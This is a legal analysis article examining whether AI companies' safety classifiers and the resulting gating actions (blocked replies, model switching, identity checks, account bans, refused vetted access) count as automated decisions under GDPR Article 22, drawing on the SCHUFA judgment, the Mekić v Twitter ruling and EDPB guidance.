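# Do AI safety classifiers make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR?

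## What safety classifiers do to users, and what Article 22 says

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer system makes about a person without human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly serious consequences for them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

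A safety classifier is an automated system that scores a user's messages, a model's replies or a pattern of use for signs of misuse, such as attempts to get help with malware or biological weapons. AI companies use these scores to block replies, move users to weaker models, demand identity documents and close accounts. Each of these consequences is a gating action. Whether Article 22 governs a gating action depends largely on how the classifier's result leads to the action and whom it affects.

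### From a flagged message to a gating action

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both use classifiers as a safeguard in addition to training the model itself. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and added separate classifier-based monitors for suspicious activity. Anthropic describes similar layers, from written policies and model training to real-time enforcement. Unlike a chatbot's refusal, which is simply a reply, a classifier's output is a separate result that the company can store, combine with others and act on.

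A freelance security tester in Lyon with a paid Claude subscription might ask Claude Fable 5.2 for code that exploits a flaw in a client's software. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to this model and everything else it reads during the conversation, including stored memory, attached files and web search results. Text that the tester never typed can therefore trigger a flag.

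A classifier typically returns a score that estimates how likely the content is to fall into a restricted category. If the score is above a threshold the company has already chosen, the result is a message-level flag, which applies to one prompt or reply. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false positives, which are flags on users or messages that broke no rule. Anthropic describes the blocking safeguards on its Fable models as intentionally broad and tells users to expect high rates of switching in cybersecurity work. If the client authorised the test, a flag on the tester may well be one of the false positives that a broad setting produces.

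Anthropic's system then immediately re-runs the request on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and displays a notice. No employee has to look at the message first.

A flag can also affect a user's later messages. According to OpenAI's help text for the GPT-5.6 models, an additional automated check can be triggered by the content of the current request or response, or by a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems have identified as potentially risky. In the second case, the user may face the check on every request to the two models concerned, including requests about unrelated topics such as cooking or tax. OpenAI also designed the checks to work across ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so activity in one product can slow down requests in the other. The user's flagged status ends after a period without further risky activity, and new risky activity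 extends it.

To run such a system, OpenAI has to keep some record of an account's earlier results, at least for a while. This produces an account-level flag, which is a classifier result or accumulated score attached to a user's account. Unlike a message-level flag, which concerns a piece of text, an account-level flag concerns the person who keeps sending such text, and it changes how the company treats that person's next message whatever the message contains. OpenAI adds that a safety notice does not by itself mean it has found a policy violation, so account-level checks rest on suspicion and don't require a finding of wrongdoing.

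The message and account levels can also merge. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which describes the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, mentions "account trust signals" among the factors the company is adding to reduce wrongful blocks. Once such signals affect the decision on a single message, the same sentence could be allowed from one account and blocked from another.

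Warnings and loss of the account come later. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its Usage Policy. For customers of its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, it ties warnings to ongoing thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. It gives no figures for those thresholds.

### Five test cases

Most of the access restrictions a flagged user is likely to face fall into five types. They differ in what the user loses and in how much the companies disclose about who decides.

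The mildest effect is a blocked reply. OpenAI holds back a GPT-5.6 response while an additional check runs, then either releases it or tells the user that the content can't be shown. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, which it associates with distillation (training a rival model on another model's output). The user loses one answer but keeps the account. The user may also lose a small amount of money, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-model-development classifiers stop before any output appears. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

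When a classifier switches a request to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer. Requests that trip the Fable 5.2 classifiers go to Opus 5 if they concern biology, chemistry, the life sciences or the development of frontier language models, and to Opus 4.8 if they concern offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic labels the reply with the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex routed high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets the user choose whether to retry on a faster, weaker model. For most people, a switch is a brief inconvenience. It affects professional biologists more, since the classifiers catch so much dual-use work (work with both beneficial and harmful applications)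 that Anthropic does not currently recommend Fable models for biology research at all.

An identity or age check requires users to prove who they are or how old they are before they can continue. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to reach certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. They then need a physical government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. Claude is open only to adults, and Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes systems that look for signs that a user is a minor. When they find such signs, Anthropic disables the account and emails the user a link to Yoti, an outside age-verification firm. Users who pass the check get their accounts back, but an adult mistaken for a minor loses access before the check begins.

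An account ban takes away the whole service. Anthropic's stated grounds include repeated violations of the Usage Policy, breaches of the terms of service and account creation from an unsupported location. Users banned under the Usage Policy can still log in to delete a consumer account or export its data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, or roughly 63,000 a day. That total covers all grounds and isn't broken down by country, so it doesn't show how many bans began with a safety classifier or how many affected people in Europe. Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the detection systems, but the company does not specify in its published explanations whether a member of that team acts before a particular ban takes effect.

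The last case is the refused application for vetted access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model under two names on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 goes to organisations that apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences. A set of safeguards and an admission decision therefore separate the two groups of users.

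Although the announcement mentions only organisations, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* opens the lowest of three tiers, Defense Access, to individuals such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting software flaws. This matters because Article 22 protects people, not companies. Every tier includes Mythos 5.2. Individual applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and accept the programme's terms, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. Anthropic does not state whether a person or a system decides at this tier. Refused applicants keep access to the generally available models and may apply again after seven days. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw approved access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

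An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not get in, including the nature of its work, Anthropic's ability to verify its identity, and the risk that advanced capabilities could be diverted to others. The current version has dropped the list. OpenAI's equivalent programme, now called Daybreak, has tiers named Blue and Red. OpenAI takes requests from individuals as well as organisations, reviews them before enabling access, and warns that approval is not automatic.

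### Whose data, and when the GDPR applies

Article 4 of the GDPR defines most of the terms used in Article 22. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, who is called the data subject. A name, email address or payment card linked to a Claude or ChatGPT account identifies its holder, so the prompts, flags and scores stored with the account are also personal data. A freelance tester in Lyon who loses an account can invoke Article 22, but a software firm cannot, because companies are not data subjects.

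The duties under Article 22 fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. In identity checks, for example, Anthropic names itself as the controller of verification data. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* described Persona, the firm that collects the ID and the selfie, as processing them on Anthropic's behalf and under its instructions. The same company can have different roles for different uses of data. A model developer may be a processor when it answers prompts for a business customer and a controller when it scores the same prompts for its own enforcement.

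Anthropic states that it receives only a pass or fail result from Yoti's age check and processes no personal data from the verification. It never sees the selfie or the document, which protects the user's privacy. But the result decides whether an identifiable person gets an account back, so it relates to that person and very likely meets the GDPR's definition of personal data.

Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as reliability, behaviour, interests or health. A score that builds up over weeks and estimates how likely an account holder is to misuse a model comes closer to that definition than a check of a single prompt that ignores who sent it.

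Many of the companies concerned are American, but the GDPR can still apply to them. Article 3 covers processing in the context of a controller's or processor's establishment in the Union, wherever the servers are. It also covers companies with no establishment there if they offer goods or services to people in the Union, paid or free, or monitor their behaviour there. Selling a chatbot subscription to customers in France meets this test, whatever their nationality, but simply having a website that Europeans can open does not. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries, so the views of Ireland's regulator carry particular weight.

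### How Article 22 works

The first paragraph of *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives the data subject a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right applies only when three conditions are met: there is a "decision", which the GDPR does not define; it is "based solely on automated processing", with or without profiling; and it produces legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status, as the loss of a state benefit does. An outcome can be similarly significant without changing any legal right, as with the refused credit application in the preamble.

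If any condition fails, Article 22 does not apply, though the rest of the GDPR still does. Which condition is in doubt depends on the case. A blocked reply is clearly automated, but losing one answer may be too minor to count as a significant effect. A refusal of vetted access could cost a freelancer paid work, but a human reviewer may have made the decision.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, written for the general public, describes processing as automated where no human intervenes and where it produces legal effects or significantly affects the person. This works as a summary, but Article 22 treats automation and effect as separate conditions. The distinction matters here because a spam filter is fully automated even though its effects are usually trivial.

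The wording speaks of a right, which might suggest that a user has to object before anything follows. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead treated the paragraph as a prohibition in principle in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, a case about credit scores. A company that makes an Article 22 decision therefore needs an exception from the start, whether or not anyone complains. Article 22(2) supplies three:

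- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller;
- EU or national law that binds the controller authorises the decision, and that law also lays down suitable safeguards;
- the data subject has given explicit consent.

A company's legitimate interest in preventing misuse is not one of the exceptions in Article 22. Article 6 of the GDPR allows much ordinary processing on the ground of legitimate interests, and a company may well rely on that ground to run a classifier. But it does not permit an Article 22 decision that follows from the classifier's result.

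Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must take suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. At a minimum, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, which may differ. This probably explains why the Data Protection Commission, writing about all three exceptions together, says only that the measures "may include" human intervention.

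Article 22(4) restricts decisions based on the GDPR's special categories of data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. Even under one of the exceptions, a controller may base an Article 22 decision on such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. Software that matches a selfie to a passport photo uses biometric data in this sense, but software that only estimates age from a face, without identifying the person, probably does not.

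People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their faith and their relationships, and a classifier that looks for malware will process those remarks along with the rest of the conversation. Article 22(4) restricts decisions *based on* sensitive data. A ban over malware requests is not obviously based on health data just because the user mentioned a diagnosis two messages earlier. A restriction is much more likely to be based on health data if it follows from a classifier's inference that the user is suicidal.

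## What the SCHUFA judgment decided and how far it reaches

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, sells scores that estimate how likely a person is to pay. It calculates a score by grouping the person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming the person will behave as that group did. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 for the first time. The Court treated the score itself as a decision, even though a bank turned the customer down. If an outside company scores chatbot users for signs of misuse, its scores could also count as decisions.

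The customer, called OQ in the judgment, applied to the German lender TeamBank for a 5,000-euro loan in July 2018, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA's database held no negative payment entries for her, but SCHUFA sent TeamBank a score of 85.96%, which corresponded to a "significantly increased to high risk". TeamBank refused the loan.

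OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If that was right, SCHUFA did not owe OQ an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it had not calculated the score.

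Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection before the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden. In October 2021, that court asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's scoring is itself an Article 22 decision when the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

### How the Court reasoned

The Court of Justice began with the three conditions of Article 22(1), which it described as cumulative (paragraph 43). It noted that the article covers acts with significant effects as well as legal ones, and that a decision "may include a measure" according to the preamble. It therefore concluded that the concept of a "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, such as the probability that someone will repay a loan (paragraphs 44 to 46).

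The Court dealt with automation in a single paragraph (47). SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described it as automated. The Court examined how SCHUFA produced the score, not how the bank reached its refusal. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that a bank employee took the final decision, but the judgment contains no such finding and the Court's answer does not depend on one. A scoring company can therefore make an Article 22 decision even if a person at another company takes the last step.

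The score affected OQ through the bank's decision. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice accepted this finding and held that a score with a "determining role" in the granting of credit significantly affects the person (paragraphs 48 to 50). The Court gave no percentage and did not explain whether "draws strongly" and "determining role" mean the same thing. Much of the later litigation is about what it left open.

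The Court also reasoned that if scoring were only preparation and only the bank could make a decision, companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them (paragraph 61). Article 22 would then not restrict the scoring, despite its effect on the person (62). The person would also have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one (63).

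Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the affected person never invokes it (paragraph 52). An AI company therefore can't make an unlawful automated ban on a user lawful by offering an appeals form. The prohibition also applies to a scoring company when its score itself counts as the decision (paragraph 64).

### A narrow and a broad reading

The court's formal answer, in paragraph 73, covers only the facts of the case. A credit information agency makes an Article 22 decision when it automatically calculates a person's likely ability to pay and a third party draws strongly on the result to "establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship" with that person. No safety classifier fits this description, because none predicts a person's ability to pay.

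On the broad reading, any automated evaluation of a person is an Article 22 decision if another company relies on it so heavily that the evaluation significantly affects the person. A classifier's estimate of the probability of misuse then takes the place of SCHUFA's estimate of the probability of default. The judgment's wording about contracts also fits fairly well. Refusing an application for vetted access prevents a contract or an extension of one, a ban terminates a contract, and a switch to a weaker model changes how the company performs the contract.

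The judgment's reasoning better supports the broad reading. The Court derived its wide concept of a decision from the text of Article 22 and from the preamble, which mentions recruitment alongside credit. Its worry about companies dividing up the work is not specific to lending. Noguera expects the interpretation to affect health, insurance, housing and employment. Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, called the judgment ground-breaking for AI-based decisions as well in a press release issued the same day, *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023).

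Even the broad reading requires another company that relies on the score, and many safety classifiers have no such company behind them.

### One company that scores and bans

When Anthropic or OpenAI runs its own classifier and bans the user itself, no third party draws on the score. This leaves little of the gap in protection that the SCHUFA argument was meant to fill, because the user knows which company to ask about the detection logic and Article 22 can apply directly to the ban. The classifier's flag is a step towards the ban, so the ban is the action that might count as an automated decision.

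The Amsterdam district court analysed a social media restriction in this way (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). In October 2023, Danny Mekić criticised European plans to scan private chats for child abuse material in a Twitter (now X) post that linked to a news article. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. Twitter's detection system flagged it, and Twitter hid his account and posts from search results without telling him. Five days later, after a further review, Twitter decided the restriction was unjustified and lifted it.

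The court held that the decision to restrict Mekić's account was automated, because a system selected posts containing certain words and restricted the account on that basis. Twitter objected that humans had set the system's parameters, but the court found this irrelevant because no human had taken part in the decision to restrict Mekić. It also found that the restriction significantly affected him, partly because he used the account for his work. The court ordered Twitter to explain the decision, but it accepted that Twitter has a responsibility to protect its platform and did not fault Twitter for restricting the account during its investigation.

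The court did not cite SCHUFA in its reasoning on Article 22 and did not need to. The case looks much like an automated suspension by an AI company, except that the trigger was a banned word rather than a request for exploit code, and the account was hidden rather than suspended.

SCHUFA still matters to a company of this kind because the Court of Justice read Article 22(1) as a prohibition and interpreted "decision" broadly. The judgment might also influence cases in which an employee approves nearly every ban the classifier proposes, although a court would probably focus there on whether the human involvement is real.

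### One company that scores and another that acts

The parallel with SCHUFA is close when one company scores users and another acts on the scores. Suppose a Spanish firm sells a coding assistant to individual subscribers. It buys scores from a moderation vendor in Dublin, whose classifier processes users' messages and rates from 0 to 100 how likely each user is to be building malware. The Spanish firm's software suspends anyone who scores 90 or more. Marta, who is writing a university paper on ransomware, scores 93 and loses her account in the week the paper is due.

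In one version of the example, the vendor chooses the signals itself, combines Marta's messages with what it has seen of her on other customers' services, and keeps a standing misuse profile that it sells to anyone who asks. It decides why and how to process her data, so it is a controller. The Court of Justice was asked about this arrangement, in which one controller sends a score to another. The Spanish firm follows the score automatically, which is more than drawing strongly on it. If the suspension affects Marta significantly, the score of 93 is itself an Article 22 decision by the vendor. The vendor then needs an exception, which may be hard to find because it has no contract with her. She can also ask the vendor how it arrived at 93.

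This doesn't exempt the Spanish firm from Article 22. Its software suspended her without human involvement, so the suspension may itself be an Article 22 decision. In SCHUFA, the Court left open whether the bank's refusal was also one.

In the other version, the Spanish firm chooses the categories of misuse and sets the threshold. The vendor scores only that firm's users, on the firm's instructions, and keeps nothing for itself. The vendor is now a processor, and its scoring legally counts as the Spanish firm's own processing. Because the Spanish firm is the only controller, the analysis is the same as if it had built the classifier in-house, and the suspension is the decision that might fall under Article 22.

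The controller owes Marta the safeguards in Article 22(3) and, under Article 15(1)(h), an explanation. In the processor version, both duties fall on the Spanish firm, which may know nothing about Marta's case except the number 93. This is in practice the same problem that worried the Court in paragraph 63, but here the law makes the customer responsible for solving it. Article 28 requires the contract with a processor to include help with requests from data subjects. A firm that buys scores without securing enough information to explain them may be unable to meet its duties.

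A vendor can be a controller even if its contract calls it a processor, because Article 28(10) treats a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing as a controller for that processing. The vendor could therefore become a controller if it uses other customers' data to score Marta or changes the categories without asking. If it reuses her messages to improve its classifier, it would probably be a controller for that reuse, though not necessarily for the score that led to her losing the account.

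Age checks raise the same question because Yoti tells Anthropic only whether a user passed or failed. If Yoti is a controller for the check, Anthropic draws on the result about as strongly as it could, because it receives nothing else from the check. If Yoti acts on Anthropic's instructions, the duties stay with Anthropic.

A model developer can also supply the score, and it is probably a controller when it scores prompts to enforce its own policies. For example, it might warn a business customer that one of the customer's users appears to be writing malware, and the customer might close that user's account to protect its own access to the model. Whether the customer drew strongly on the warning would depend on what else it looked at before acting.

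### What counts as drawing strongly

The Wiesbaden court decided OQ's case on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the bank refused the loan. PPC Land reports that TeamBank consulted SCHUFA's score for every application and used it at several stages of its assessment. The bank argued that the score was just one of many factors, including income and existing debts. The court held that the bank's reliance on the score was enough, whether or not other factors also influenced the outcome. It gave weight to SCHUFA having built a special scoring model for TeamBank's riskier loans, since a lender has little reason to commission such a model unless it means to use it. A court could draw the same inference if a moderation vendor trained a classifier specially for one platform. The Wiesbaden court required the Hesse commissioner to act against SCHUFA and allowed an appeal.

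Other German courts disagree about how much a claimant has to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* collects the rulings:

- The Leipzig Regional Court (May 2024) considered an abstract risk that the score would determine decisions sufficient.
- The Bamberg Regional Court (March 2025) inferred a determining role from the commercial use of the score and from letters by banks. It accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal, and awarded €1,000.
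- The Bayreuth Regional Court (April 2025) presumed a determining role, which SCHUFA could rebut but in the court's view did not. It awarded €3,000 for several violations.
- The higher regional courts in Munich (February 2025) and Nuremberg (June 2025) rejected any general presumption and required specific proof that the score had determined the decision in question.

SCHUFA announced appeals against the Leipzig, Bamberg and Bayreuth judgments.

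Courts that reject the presumption rely partly on German credit law, which requires lenders to consider income, collateral and other assets, so a bank that follows the law should not rely on the score alone. Those rules don't apply to chatbot accounts, so this reason for rejecting the presumption is weaker when a platform suspends users at a fixed threshold.

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), ruled on a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier that had used KSV1870's score. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and transmitting the complainant's scores for use in automated decisions unless he consents, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

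The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, has since required a concrete decision rather than the mere possibility that a score had some influence. A mail-order company had requested a man's credit score in April 2019, and its system could automatically stop customers with bad scores from paying by invoice or in instalments. The lower court considered it enough that scores were a decisive factor in how the company dealt with customers. On 11 June 2026, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment because nobody had established whether the company had actually made a decision about this man, or what effect it had on him.

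Under the Leipzig approach, Marta could challenge the Dublin vendor's scoring before anyone suspended her, provided that platforms generally act on the vendor's scores. Under the approach of the higher German courts and the Austrian court, she could challenge it only after a suspension, and she would need evidence that the score determined the suspension. The Spanish firm would hold that evidence, and she may not know that a vendor was involved.

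There are few rulings outside credit scoring so far, and the main ones concern platforms that restricted their users. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that, in a ruling published in March 2025, the Amsterdam court upheld penalty payments of €4,000 a day against X for failing to give Mekić the information it owed him. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes a later appeal judgment on how much X could black out of its internal moderation notes as trade secrets, and mentions no ruling on Article 22. The Article 22 finding therefore remains a first-instance decision.

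A court in Ghent reached a similar result against Meta, which had reduced a user's visibility. The court found that Meta had not disclosed the existence, logic and expected consequences of its automated decision-making, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*. Neither dispute involved a score from an outside company, so they do not show how courts will treat a moderation vendor.

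European regulators appear willing to apply Article 22 well beyond credit. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Skadden's *Platform Regulation and Privacy* (2025) notes that the draft suggests even recommender systems may make automated decisions. The law firm calls this expansive but not necessarily surprising after SCHUFA. The digital rights group EDRi (2025) welcomed the draft's position that platforms are controllers when they process personal data to moderate content. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) asked the EDPB to clarify that voluntary searches for illegal content are unlikely to fall under Article 22, because most moderation decisions lack the effects that Article 22 requires.

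### The case for confining the judgment

Some lawyers think the Court generalised from unusual or even mistaken facts. Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* criticises the premise that banks nearly always follow the score. In its lawyers' experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider other factors too. The lawyers also think the Hamburg commissioner's extension of the judgment to AI overlooks systems whose output is only one factor in a decision and does not determine it.

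This is a good objection to treating every AI score as a decision, but it gives less protection to a vendor that only adds a contract clause requiring the platform to look at each case. The Court of Justice relied on a finding about what the bank did in practice, and a platform that suspends everyone who scores above 90 draws strongly on the score despite such a clause.

The judgment also covers a score only if the decision based on it has legal or similarly significant effects. Clark and Grentzenberg (2023) think it likely that many of SCHUFA's customers don't use scores for significant decisions. Their example is an online shop that uses a score only to decide whether a customer pays before or after delivery. If the Spanish firm used Marta's score only to show her a warning, the vendor would very probably have made no Article 22 decision about her, even if the firm followed the score closely.

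The judgment also concerned a score about a person. A flag on a single message may evaluate only the text, so the Court's finding that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling does not automatically apply to it. An account-level score like Marta's is much closer to what SCHUFA produced.

The judgment is also hard to apply to companies that sell the same score to many customers. A score of 93 may be an Article 22 decision when one platform suspends users automatically, but not when another sends the case to a moderator who investigates and often disagrees. The vendor therefore cannot tell whether its score is an Article 22 decision without knowing how each customer uses it. The Austrian requirement of a concrete decision narrows the problem, but it makes the vendor's duties depend on something it may learn about only when a suspended user complains. A vendor could reduce the uncertainty by asking customers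 before the sale how they act on its scores and how often they overrule them.

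## Whether a classifier's flag is a decision about a person

SCHUFA's score was a prediction about OQ herself. A safety classifier may score only the words in a message, and an AI company could argue from this difference that a flag never leads to a decision about a person. The argument has three premises:

- A classifier evaluates text, such as a prompt that asks for working malware.
- The content of a text is not a personal aspect of whoever sent it.
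- Article 22 covers only decisions that evaluate someone's personal aspects.

If all three are true, a company could close an account automatically over one flagged prompt without needing any exception in Article 22(2), however much the user lost.

### What a classifier evaluates

The GDPR applies to prompts linked to an account because they are personal data. *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), gives the example of a video creator whose main income comes from the platform. An automated system classifies one of the creator's videos as a breach of the rules, and the platform removes it. The ICO calls this a decision "about that particular user", although the system analysed only the video. The guidance is at most persuasive in the EU because the UK has its own version of the GDPR, and the ICO has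 had the guidance under review since Parliament changed the law in June 2025.

EU regulators take a similar view of content detection. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) warn that detection tools may produce wrong results "about a data subject's involvement in abusive practices", and that removing content could significantly affect the person who posted it. The draft concerns illegal content on services covered by the Digital Services Act (DSA), whereas many flagged prompts break only a company's own rules. But the DSA now covers at least one chatbot. The law professor Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026.

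Some classifiers also evaluate more than the text of a message. Anthropic's Fable classifiers read stored memory, which may include the user's job or earlier projects. Account trust signals also concern the user rather than the message. The more a score depends on such information, the less plausible the claim that the classifier evaluates only text.

A classifier that looks at a single message can still lead to an action against the sender, as when Twitter hid Danny Mekić's whole account over one post. Unlike a blocked reply, which affects one request, a suspension also stops the user's later requests, whatever they contain.

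### When a message reveals a personal aspect

The GDPR defines profiling as the automated evaluation of personal aspects, including behaviour, and asking for exploit code is behaviour in the ordinary sense of the word. But if every message counts as behaviour and every automated reading of a message counts as an evaluation, the definition also covers spell-checkers.

The regulators' main guidance on Article 22 avoids this result. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018), issued by the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, stress that the objective of the processing must be to evaluate the person. The Working Party reads "evaluate" to involve some assessment or judgement about a person. A business that sorts customers by age or gender only to get an overview of its clientele therefore does not profile them.

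On this approach, whether a classifier result is profiling depends on what the company uses it for. Suppose the security tester in Lyon sends a prompt that scores 0.93 for malware. If the company uses the score to withhold one reply, it needs to know only what the prompt asks for. If it closes the account, it has probably also concluded something about the tester, because withholding the reply would have dealt with the prompt. A company usually excludes someone because it expects them to do the same thing again.

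The company could answer that the ban is a penalty for breaking a rule and involves no prediction. This is reasonable if the system closes every account after one prohibited prompt. It is less convincing if the company waits for a pattern of violations, since the pattern matters mainly as evidence about the user.

### Whether Article 22 requires profiling

The remaining premise depends on the meaning of "including profiling" in Article 22(1). On the broad reading, profiling is one example of automated processing, so a decision can fall under the article without it. On the narrow reading, the decision must involve an evaluation of the person.

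The Article 29 Working Party supports the broad reading. It writes that companies can make automated decisions "with or without profiling" and gives speeding fines as an example. A fine based only on a speed camera's evidence is an automated decision that doesn't necessarily involve profiling. It becomes a decision based on profiling if the authority monitors the driver's habits over time and sets the fine according to earlier violations. However, the guidance is not entirely consistent, because it also lists Article 22(1) decisions among three ways of *using* profiling.

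The narrow reading draws on the preamble and on the history of the rule. Recital 71, which explains Article 22, describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects relating to him or her". Article 15 of the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, included a similar condition in the article itself. It covered decisions based on processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Bygrave (2000) accordingly analysed that article together with automated profiling in *Minding the machine*. The title of Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, also links the GDPR right to profiling.

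The SCHUFA judgment supports both sides. In paragraph 58, the Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) wrote that the processing behind automated decisions involves the evaluation of personal aspects, which favours the narrow reading. But the Court took this from recital 71 while explaining the article's purpose. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, so the Court did not need to decide whether Article 22 also covers processing that falls short of profiling.

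The broad reading fits the article better. "Including" normally introduces part of a larger group, and the EU legislature moved the condition about personal aspects out of the article and into the preamble. A preamble can help interpret an article but can't add a condition to it. The narrow reading has a sensible purpose, since people have more reason to fear automated judgments about them than automated checks of facts. Until the Court decides the point, a company that relies on the narrow reading takes a considerable legal risk.

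The two readings often lead to the same result, because most bans for misuse involve some judgement about the user. They differ more clearly when a company automatically closes an account because someone created it from an unsupported country. The system checks a location but does not evaluate the person's reliability or conduct. The closure could fall under Article 22 on the broad reading but probably not on the narrow one.

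Industry groups object to the regulators' approach. Bitkom called it "excessive" to treat most automated enforcement as automated decision-making and argued that the draft guidelines disregard precautions companies already take, such as risk assessments. Those precautions may reduce the harm from a bad decision, but a company that takes them may still be making automated decisions.

A consultation report by the EDPB (2026) records similar concerns about automated removal of illegal content. More than half of the 33 responses came from companies and business associations. In reply, the EDPB accepted that content moderation is a matter of substantial public interest and said that the DSA provides suitable safeguards under the exception for decisions authorised by law. Its use of that exception suggests that it thinks automated moderation can fall within Article 22. The final version of the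 EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September 2026, keeps the position that even a recommender system's choice of content may be a "decision" if the consequences are serious.

### From filtering text to predicting intent

Safety systems range from filters that check a text without storing it to models that predict what a person will do. The closer a system is to predicting behaviour, the more likely it is to involve profiling. A company can change where a system falls in this range by using its results for a new purpose.

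A filter might scan a prompt for malware, block the reply and delete the result. There is little reason to call this profiling. The filter resembles a speed camera that issues fines, although a fine is a legal penalty and a blocked reply is usually a minor inconvenience.

In the ICO's view, a tool that only looks for exact matches is not making a decision when it removes links to a web address that humans have already put on a list of known child abuse material. The Amsterdam court rejected Twitter's similar-sounding defence that its staff had set the system's parameters. The two positions are compatible if what matters is whether humans had reviewed the specific content. Humans had examined the listed web page, but nobody at Twitter had examined Mekić's post before the system restricted him. Safety classifiers estimate the probability that new text is harmful, so the exact-match exception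 rarely applies to them.

**A model's own refusal.** A chatbot can also decline a request because of its training, without a separate classifier. The Court's concept of a decision is broad enough to include a calculated probability, so the form of the output does not settle whether a refusal is a decision. But in most cases a refusal resembles the stateless filter, because it responds to one request and the user can immediately ask something else.

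A refusal is closer to profiling if the model relies on what it has inferred about the user. Suppose a man asks how to find someone's address after spending an hour describing his anger at a former partner. If the model refuses because it infers that he is a danger to her, the refusal involves an assessment of his likely behaviour. That assessment might never be used outside the conversation. But if the company counts refusals and restricts accounts with many of them, it uses refusals as it uses classifier flags and should expect the same legal treatment.

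**A message-level flag stored on the account.** A stored flag is a record, possibly mistaken, of something an identifiable person did. Storing it does not in itself evaluate anyone, since a company might keep flags only to measure its classifier's error rate. The Article 29 Working Party points out that a simple automated process can become one based on profiling, depending on how the controller uses the data. With stored flags, this happens when the company consults them to decide how to treat the user's next message.

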